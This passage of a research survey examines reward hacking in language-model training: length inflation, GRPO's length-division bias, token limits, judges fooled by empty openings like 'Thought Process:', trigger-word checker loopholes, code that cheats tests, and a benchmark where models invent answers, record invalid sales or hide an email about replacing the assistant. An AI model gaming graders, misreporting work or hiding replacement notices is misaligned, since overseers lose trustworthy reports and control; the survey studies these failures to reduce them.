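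Some newer reward models have the opposite bias and favor shorter text. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could identify correct solutions to school mathematics problems, using rewrites that were at least two to three times longer but kept the same answer. DeBERTa, an older model, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, a newer model, the figures were 71.0% and 84.9%. But a preference for concise mathematics does not guarantee concise chat answers, since another Skywork reward model supplied the reward in the next case.

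### Rescaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (March 2026), Li, Lou and colleagues introduced GR3 (group relative reward rescaling), a variant of GRPO. They trained two Qwen3 chat models with ordinary GRPO and with GR3, then tested them on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge's verdicts without adjusting for length, and AlpacaEval, which reports a length-controlled win rate.

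| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

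GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. Training with GR3 instead raised the score to 92.8 with almost no change in length, so the larger model did not need longer answers to improve. The smaller model shows the clearest sign of gaming, because GRPO raised its Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled win rate by six. This suggests that much of the gain in score came from length.

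For an answer of length ℓ in a group whose mean length is ℓ_mean, GR3 changes the reward R to:

rescaled reward = R / (1 + α × ℓ / ℓ_mean)

The denominator grows with length, so a longer answer keeps a smaller fraction of its reward. The constant α sets the strength of the effect.

An example with invented rewards shows how GR3 differs from subtracting a length penalty. Suppose that doubling an answer from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens always raises its quality reward by 0.10. One method subtracts 0.20 from the reward per thousand tokens, and the other is GR3 with α at 0.33, the value Li and colleagues used for mathematics. Weak and strong answers form separate groups.

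| Answer | Tokens | Quality reward | After subtraction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, short | 1,000 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Weak, long | 2,000 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Strong, short | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Strong, long | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Subtraction favours the shorter answer by the same margin whether both answers are weak or both are strong. Rescaling favours the longer of two weak answers and the shorter of two strong ones. The two methods differ even more on a worthless two-word reply. Subtraction gives it a reward of almost zero, which is higher than either weak answer gets, so a policy that does badly on a question can raise its reward by replying this way. Rescaling gives it a reward of zero, which is the lowest in the group.

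In their analysis, subtracting a length penalty gives length a fixed weight in the advantage, while rescaling the reward weights length by the quality reward. In their experiments, subtraction lowered the quality reward at every strength they tried because the policy quickly shortened its answers. The penalties in *AffectGPT-RL* and *CoRe* also multiply the reward, so they should also weight length by quality.

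Rescaling works only if the reward is never negative. A longer answer has its reward multiplied by a smaller fraction, which would bring a negative reward closer to zero and so favour length. The researchers avoid this by passing the difference between each answer's raw score and that of a reference answer through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1.

The sigmoid may also explain how GR3 controls length in chat with an α of only 0.00133. At that setting, an answer of twice the mean length loses about 0.13% more of its reward than one of mean length. If a longer answer raises the difference in raw scores from 0 to 1, the sigmoid rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the penalty is negligible. If the difference rises from 7 to 8, the sigmoid rises only from 0.9991 to 0.9997, and the penalty outweighs the gain. The penalty would then matter mainly once the policy's answers are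 far better than the reference. This fits the observed pattern, in which answers grew longer early in training and shorter later.

GR3 measures length against the group's mean, so it does not penalise a whole group for becoming longer. The median-duration reward for speech had the same weakness, but it favoured readings near the middle. GR3 favours shorter answers within every group, so it continues to push against any growth.

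### When longer answers are better

One objection to making scores independent of length is that length is often a legitimate part of quality. Zhao and colleagues concede that people tend to prefer a thorough explanation with evidence to a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail. If so, the correction removes some of what people want along with the bias.

The objection also applies to the estimate that length accounted for 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT. That estimate relies on comparing answers of similar length, so if training had taught the policy to add a useful example to each answer, the method would still attribute much of the resulting gain to length. Length-controlled win rates may similarly remove credit for useful detail as well as for padding.

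Two other tests also examine length. The rewrites in *One Bias After Another* make a solution wordier without changing its content, so they test the effect of padding but not of useful detail. *BiasReducer* (2026) takes a large collection of human votes between chatbot answers and selects cases where people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted one. A reward model that equates length with quality would fail the cases about length, but one that always favoured the shorter answer would pass them. The test is therefore most informative alongside cases where people chose the longer answer.

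Even a reward model that passes these tests may teach a policy unwanted behavior. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, repeating each setting with four random seeds. Increasing the penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's stated confidence rose on average from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable indicator of whether its answers were right.

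Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the answers would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up words, so a policy penalized for length can drop them, and reward models tend to score the result as confident.

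Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the trained policy's confidence and tendency to agree with users, as well as the length and accuracy of its answers. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than been replaced by another. It remains unknown whether rescaling the reward also makes a policy overconfident, because Lamparth and colleagues used subtraction in their own experiment, and Li and colleagues tested their chat models only on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

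## Reasoning models trained for correct answers under token limits

Reasoning models tend to write more as training goes on, even when their reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one. A reward model may score long chat answers more highly, but this kind of reward does not depend on length. Some of the extra text helps the models reach the answer, and some results from a bias in the training formula. The token limit affects how much longer the responses become.

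A reasoning model writes out its working, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then states an answer. In the simplest form of training, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of the working. Some models learn to fool the checker, but training can also lead to outputs of the wrong length even when the checker grades every answer correctly.

### When longer reasoning helps

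*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Ant Group. The last stage of its training used three token limits, each with its own instruction in the prompt. The table gives the model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Setting | Limit in training (tokens) | Average tokens used | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2026 (%) |
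|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 2,353 | 68.8 | 52.5 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 8,085 | 90.8 | 74.1 |
| High | 64,000 | 20,817 | 91.4 | 78.4 |

Going from the low to the medium setting raised accuracy by about 22 points on both contests. The high setting used more than 2.5 times as many tokens as the medium one and added 0.6 points on AIME and 4.3 on HMMT.

Earlier in training, much of the growth in output length was wasteful, as outputs kept getting longer even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. Tang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, under limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the higher limit, the average output was nearly twice as long, but the reward was only slightly higher. The model wrote longer outputs on all questions, including those that did not need them.

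### A penalty divided by length

One cause of unhelpful growth is in the formula that turns rewards into updates. GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, then divides by the output's length:

weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the output

Suppose a model answers one question four times and gets it right twice. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1.

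| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token with a constant divisor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Correct, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Correct, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

GRPO divides the reward or penalty for each answer by the answer's length in tokens. If a short wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, a wrong answer ten times as long gets only 0.001 per token. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly, and the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours the short ones.

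Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the token limit, so a token's weight no longer depends on output length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation.

They compared the two formulas by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on competition mathematics. At first, outputs lengthened as the reward rose under both formulas. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's outputs kept growing. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes, the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence that wrong answers drive the growth. With a simpler training method, the model's outputs were longer when it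 learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned only from correct ones.

A flaw in the optimiser, not the reward, makes wrong answers grow longer. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so a policy gains no reward by lengthening it. The growth is therefore not specification gaming as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a high score. A more accurate checker would not stop the growth, but changing one line of the training code might.

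Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same bias in five open-source implementations of PPO, which divide by length although PPO's published formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because text comes in blocks of fixed length. The division may have caused some of the growth in output length that researchers had often taken as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work.

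### Conflicting results on the correction

Other teams disagree about what the division does. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also attributes unhealthy growth in output length to it, because it weakens the penalty on long outputs full of gibberish and repetition. But when Tang and colleagues trained their 104-billion-parameter model both ways, outputs grew considerably longer without the division and stayed about the same length with it.

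These results can be reconciled, because dividing by length makes wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter. Removing the division removes both effects, and their balance could differ across models and question sets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when outputs lengthen without becoming more accurate, but given the evidence from *Ring-Zero*, this correction may sometimes make the problem worse.

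Tang and colleagues explain the growth in output length as a shortcut: the model learns that producing more tokens is a safer way to accumulate reward. But their reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for correct formatting, so it does not accumulate with length. Without the division by length, long outputs carry more total weight in the update, so this growth also seems to come from the optimiser.

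They used both formulas in turn. In the first stage of training, they omitted the division to encourage longer reasoning. They then took the shortest correct solution to each question, removed redundant steps and trained the original model to imitate the results. Finally, they resumed reinforcement learning with the division restored. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after imitation and 92.5% after the second round of reinforcement learning. Their model used an average of 6,368 tokens on AIME problems that it and four other models all solved, less than half as many as any of the others.

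### What a hard limit does to the reward

Developers limit the number of tokens a model can generate. An output that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong. A sound argument that needed another 200 tokens gets the same reward as nonsense, which makes the reward a noisy measure of reasoning quality. If the training formula also divides the penalty by output length, these truncated outputs receive the smallest penalty per token, because no outputs are longer.

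The *DAPO* developers first tried leaving truncated outputs out of the update. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Leaving them out also removes any pressure to finish on time, so the developers added a graded penalty. For an output of ℓ tokens, it is:

length penalty = 0, if ℓ is at most 16,384

length penalty = (16,384 − ℓ) / 4,096, if ℓ is between 16,384 and 20,480

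length penalty = −1, if ℓ is above 20,480

*DAPO* gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, the length penalty is −0.5, so a correct answer receives 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. The penalty discourages long outputs, but even a correct answer that ends exactly at the limit receives 0, which is more than a wrong answer of any length.

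Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% when the developers added this penalty, and the full system reached 50%. They added its components in a fixed order, so these differences do not show what each would contribute alone.

### Training under a tight limit

Developers can also set a token limit deliberately to shorten reasoning. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA set a limit of 4,000 tokens when training reasoning models that had often written more than 10,000. At the start, all 16 samples for nearly half of the questions earned no reward, mostly because they all exceeded the limit. Such groups have zero advantages, so the policy learned mainly from questions it could already answer briefly. With ordinary GRPO, outputs became shorter but accuracy on AIME fell steadily.

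The researchers attribute the loss to the optimiser rather than to the limit, and made three changes. They divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. They discarded questions on which all 16 samples received the same reward. They relaxed a cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability, because the cap mostly affected words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

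| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME tokens | MATH (%) | MATH tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, before | 29.79 | 16,916 | 84.31 | 5,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, after | 34.38 | 3,551 | 86.95 | 1,652 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, before | 55.40 | 13,241 | 93.60 | 3,999 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, after | 55.62 | 3,230 | 94.21 | 1,634 |
| Nemotron-8B, before | 66.40 | 9,899 | 95.40 | 3,069 |
| Nemotron-8B, after | 63.54 | 3,867 | 95.00 | 1,843 |

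The two DeepSeek models became slightly more accurate while using 59% to 79% fewer tokens. Much of the reduction came from wrong answers. On AIME, the larger model's average number of reasoning steps fell from 736 to 131 in wrong answers and from 245 to 108 in correct ones.

Nemotron-8B, a stronger model trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens, lost almost three points on AIME. The researchers suspect that the public training questions were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by scaling down the largest quarter of the parameter changes and adding only those to the original model. The combined model scored 66.66% with 5,013 tokens, about half as many as the original model used.

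These figures compare each model with its own starting point. But further training on mathematics may improve a model anyway, so matching the starting accuracy does not prove that the limit does no harm. Li and colleagues, who introduced GR3, made a stricter comparison with ordinary training after 800 steps of each method. They imposed a 4,000-token limit using a simpler method than *DLER*. The brevity penalty in the table applies only to correct answers and is larger for those that are long compared with others in their group.

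| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME tokens | MATH500 (%) | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Brevity penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Brevity penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |

The token limit lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on AIME, where problems often need long solutions, but by less than a point on the easier MATH500. The brevity penalty left AIME accuracy intact but lowered MATH500 accuracy by up to 27 points. A developer who tested only one kind of problem could have missed a large drop on the other.

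### Rewards for brevity

The damage to easy problems is less surprising in light of how a length penalty interacts with GRPO. A common reward, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses, is:

reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct

reward = 0, if it is wrong

Developers keep γ small so that correctness matters more than length, but a small γ does not reduce the pressure to shorten answers to questions that the policy always answers correctly. Suppose four correct answers to an easy question have lengths of 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens. If γ is 0.00001, their rewards range only from 0.991 to 0.988. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these rewards into the same advantages as in the example of the four readings, and would do so even if γ were ten times smaller. Because the rewards differ only by length, the policy may keep shortening its reasoning until it begins to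 make mistakes.

A length penalty can also lower accuracy on hard problems. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports on models that reason before making a decision. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, a four-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points on examples where it had previously written fewer than 512 tokens, but lost 5.9 points where it had written between 2,048 and 4,095. An average over all examples would partly hide the loss. Accuracy on a test of paired decisions was 52.9% with a 512-token budget and 61.7% with no penalty, but with no penalty about a third of the outputs failed to finish within 4,096 tokens. A 27-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning was already short, showed no clear change under the same kind of training.

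A strong enough length penalty can make training fail. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) describes how the penalty comes to dominate the reward and accuracy then gradually falls. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) explains that an excessive penalty can bring the reward for a long, correct answer close to zero, so that training barely favors it over a wrong one. Penalties that adjust during training can avoid some of these problems. *Leash* (2025) used one to shorten a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME outputs from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, with the stated aim of removing only redundant reflection.

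A learned reward may favour brevity without anyone intending it. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took its reward from a network that scored reasoning. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, shorter ones tended to score higher (the correlation between score and length was −0.43), and the policy's outputs became 35% shorter during training. When the researchers fully corrected the scores for length, outputs became 34% longer instead.

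### When the reasoning disappears

A model can stop reasoning even when brevity is not rewarded. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. The reward was based on the final choice and the format. After about 23,000 steps, the outputs suddenly became very long and the reward collapsed. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens and stayed that short, giving a choice in the required format with no reasoning. The reward recovered to roughly its earlier level.

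The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking. That label is fair if the developers wanted reasons that a person could check. If they wanted only accurate predictions, the model had found a way to make them with much less computation. The recovered reward suggests that its reasoning had contributed little.

*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports the more favourable interpretation in a similar task. The model received several candidate solutions and had to produce a final answer. During training, its reasoning became shorter until the model often just copied the placeholder text from the instructions. A version trained to answer directly was only slightly less accurate, probably because the candidates already contained most of the necessary work.

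### Budgets stated in the prompt

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 does not reliably keep to a reasoning budget given in its prompt, which is unsurprising because its training did not reward doing so. In a small follow-up experiment, the researchers added several versions of a budget term to the reward. Only one version produced consistent adherence to the budget, and it also raised accuracy when the prompt allowed more reasoning.

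Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) developed the idea further in *L1*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a target of between 100 and 4,000 tokens in each prompt. The reward for the version called L1-Exact is:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |target − length|

This formula rewards padding. With a target of 3,600 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.22, while the same answer padded to 3,600 tokens scores 1. With a target of 4,000, a correct answer of 600 tokens scores −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly 4,000 tokens.

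On mathematics tests, L1-Exact's outputs averaged within about 3% of the target length. In that average, outputs that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which counts misses in both directions, was 18%, and further training reduced it to 10%. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower than for a comparable model trained without length targets.

At least some of the extra tokens were useful, since accuracy on mathematics rose steadily with each doubling of length. Words associated with checking and self-correction were also about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in those of 512. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy depended less on length, so more of the additional text was probably unnecessary.

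A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. A wrong answer gets no reward, whatever its length. A correct answer gets 0.5 if its length equals the maximum, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, so padding never increases the reward. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model trained without targets, sometimes with half as many tokens as L1-Exact. With short answers averaging 720 tokens, it scored 46.2% across four mathematics tests, while a related model without reasoning training scored 41.0% with 752.

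*Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical reasoning model whose reward included a term for length. The model learned to raise its score by repeating phrases. The developers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences, but this would not catch padding that uses new wording.

### Guesses at the limit and text after the answer

Near the token limit, a model can abandon a solution and output a guess. Tang and colleagues observed this in their trillion-parameter model and named it "context anxiety". In one example, the question asks how many triangles appear in a ten-by-ten grid with one diagonal drawn. After a long attempt to count them, the model's output refers to the time already invested and gives 20 as an educated guess. The correct number is 110, since each triangle is formed by the diagonal, one of the 11 horizontal lines and one of the 10 vertical lines that cross the diagonal at a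 different point from that horizontal line.

The reward encourages such guesses. An unfinished output earns nothing, while a wrong answer in the right format still earns the format point, and a lucky guess earns the point for correctness as well. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) creates a similar incentive by giving −1 to an output that exceeds the limit and treating it as a worse failure than a wrong answer. Guessing is sensible in an examination, but it can mislead a user who sees only the final answer. Tang and colleagues do not report how often such guesses occurred.

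Text outside the part that a reward examines can also grow. An early version of the *Ring-Zero* format only required the model to mark where its reasoning began and ended. Outputs quickly became longer while the reward stayed flat, because the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer and was not penalized for it. Tang and colleagues then required the model to mark the answer as well and stop immediately after it, which ended the growth.

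A penalty that counted only the marked reasoning would leave the same gap, since the policy could do its working in the answer instead. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) therefore uses separate length terms for the reasoning and the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different safeguard that reduces the reward for a correct response according to how many words such as "wait" and "hmm" it contains, except on mathematics and reasoning tasks in the model's thinking mode. A policy could avoid this penalty by dropping those words and keeping the reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck avoided the gap by counting the whole output, and the ratio of reasoning to final solution in their model stayed fairly stable as the budget changed.

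## Answers and code that satisfy the checker without doing the task

The checkers that grade reasoning models make mistakes, and a policy can earn the full accuracy reward by giving a wrong answer that a checker accepts.

### What each kind of checker misses

The simplest checker is text matching. A program extracts the final answer from the output, ignoring the working, and compares it with the known answer, using rules for things like fractions and units. When it errs, it usually rejects a correct answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs on mathematics. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected about 14% of correct answers. For example, "180 minutes" may fail to match "3 hours".

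A language model can act as the judge instead. It receives the question, the known answer and the policy's response, and replies yes or no. Judges handle unfamiliar wording better but tend to accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one comparison on the same mathematics test, text matching rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

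For code, the checker usually runs the program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The tests cover only the inputs their writers chose, so a program can pass and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that a deliberate search for incorrect fixes that pass the tests found one for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

### A reward for format alone

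Some rewards do not depend on the answer. A small open experiment in 2026 used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on 100 school mathematics problems. The prompt asked for the final answer between two tags. One run rewarded only the tags, another rewarded any output that contained the right number, and a third combined the two rewards. Accuracy in the table is the share of outputs whose last number was the right answer.

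| Reward | Format before | Format after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.228 | 0.025 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 | 0.838 | 0.258 | 0.325 |

With the format reward, any number between the tags earned full marks, so training did nothing to preserve the working that led to right answers. After 20 of the 100 steps, format had reached 0.967 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. In the second run, the model neglected format in the same way. The combined reward improved both format and accuracy. Each result comes from a single run with 50 evaluation problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.228 to 0.025.

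In the same experiment, the measured accuracy depended heavily on the rule for extracting an answer. A language model graded 500 outputs from the untrained model and marked 140 as having the right final answer. A rule that checked only the text between the tags missed 96 of the 140. A rule that accepted the right number anywhere in the output missed only five, but it also credited 57 wrong outputs, because the number can appear partway through the working.

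### When a mistake becomes an exploit

Many checker errors do little harm. Suppose a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*:

average advantage of being correct = 1 − a − b

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, a correct answer earns on average 0.7 more than an incorrect one, instead of 1 more. The policy still learns to be correct, but more slowly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the formula still gives correct answers an advantage of 0.4.

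The formula fails when the checker's errors depend on something the policy can control. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted any answer containing a trigger, the word "python". The policy trained with it got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with an accurate checker. When a similar loophole worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The drop in accuracy depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start of training and how much extra reward the trigger brought. A rare error can therefore do more damage than a common one if the policy happens to produce the trigger and can then repeat it at will.

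### Empty phrases that a judge accepts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a loophole of this kind when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judge, a large general-purpose model called Qwen2.5-72B, kept approving them. By the end, according to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the outputs were just "Thought Process:".

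The researchers then submitted ten empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Some were openings like these, in several languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
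| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with empty openings added | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Qwen judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted empty responses more often than those with 7 to 14 billion, which combined good judgement with fairly low error rates. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average error rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

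Hiding the question helped much more. On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. This may be because a judge that can read the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the known answer, and marks the response correct. The remedy suits mathematics better than other subjects, where a judge often needs the question to interpret the answer. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

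To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judging examples and had GPT-4o-mini write solutions. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, labelled it as wrong, added it to the original set and trained the judge on the result. None of these sentences matched the ten test responses. The repaired judge agreed with people about as well as before. Ordinary training as a judge had already cut the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the added examples removed most of the remaining errors, as the last two rows of the table show.

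It is easier for a judge to resist a fixed list of phrases than a policy that can try new ones throughout training. Huang and colleagues tested judges in both ways. Their checker used text matching first and sent only the answers that failed to match to a small judge. With an off-the-shelf judge, the policy's average accuracy on six mathematics tests reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for text matching alone. Training the judge on labelled examples made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy learned to fool it and reached an average accuracy of only 55.6% at best. Judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation.

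### Passing software tests

Policies have exploited software tests by writing code that works only for the test inputs, altering the tests, and copying existing solutions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a model trained partly to repair software sometimes found a published fix for a bug and based its own on it. The resulting code may be correct, so more thorough tests would not catch the problem. The developers wanted to reward the model for working out a repair from the bug report, but copied fixes could pass the tests too.

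Weak tests do not always lead to exploitation. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, tests that accepted some wrong programs inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20.

Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured cheating directly by checking both whether the code passes its tests, which a policy can manipulate, and whether the mathematics is right. They found that models could learn to cheat during imitation learning when as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating, and that reinforcement learning then amplified this behavior. In the survey's more mixed summary of their results, cheating took hold in two of six cases that began with such examples and in two of eight that began without them, so the examples were neither necessary nor sufficient. At its peak, cheating accounted for 80% to 90% of outputs.

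### Eight tests of finished models

A trained model may game a score even when it gets no reward for doing so. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, including the data-entry task with the empty file, to measure how often this happens.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sharing a feedback link less often with hostile customers than with friendly ones |
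| Data entry | Inventing an answer to the missing task |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the assistant more often than a similar email about other software |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one whose expected output is wrong |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well |
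| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that the prompt links to a high reward |

All the leading models tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Average rates were highest for easy coding problems, revealed scores and sales. Most of these models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

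Some settings measure gaming more cleanly than others. In the sales task, the prompt calls the quota the model's top priority and tells it only to "avoid" large discounts and sales of a product that will soon be discontinued, so a model that records such a sale may have misjudged which instruction matters more. In the customer service and email settings, the gaming rate is the difference between two conditions, with negative differences counted as zero, so chance alone can make it slightly positive. The researchers acknowledge possible ambiguities but note that at least one model had a low rate in most settings, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough.

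### What reasoning training changed

The researchers also compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The smallest increase was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned by imitating the output of reasoning models. The next smallest was 56%, between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1.

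Averaged across models, the rate of gaming about quadrupled in the coding settings (a 301% increase) and rose by 43% in the others. Much of the training was on mathematics and code, so the models may have learned similar exploits there. Greater skill probably also contributed, since some models had been too weak to cheat at data entry, one of the coding settings. The paired models also differ in more than one respect. For example, the later OLMo model had also gone through DPO.

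Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning it taught. Varying the amount of reasoning gave only weak evidence. All six models in this test gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. In the sales task, more reasoning made the Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more.

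Instructions reduced gaming but did not end it. Telling models to skip an impossible data-entry task brought the rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. A similar instruction was less effective in the coding tasks. Across the settings with impossible tasks, this option considerably reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but other models gamed as much as before or slightly more. Forbidding the specific exploit in each setting, which is possible only when the exploit is already known, nearly eliminated invalid sales. It also lowered the overall rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but it made less difference in coding.

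### A local trick or an aim of pleasing the grader

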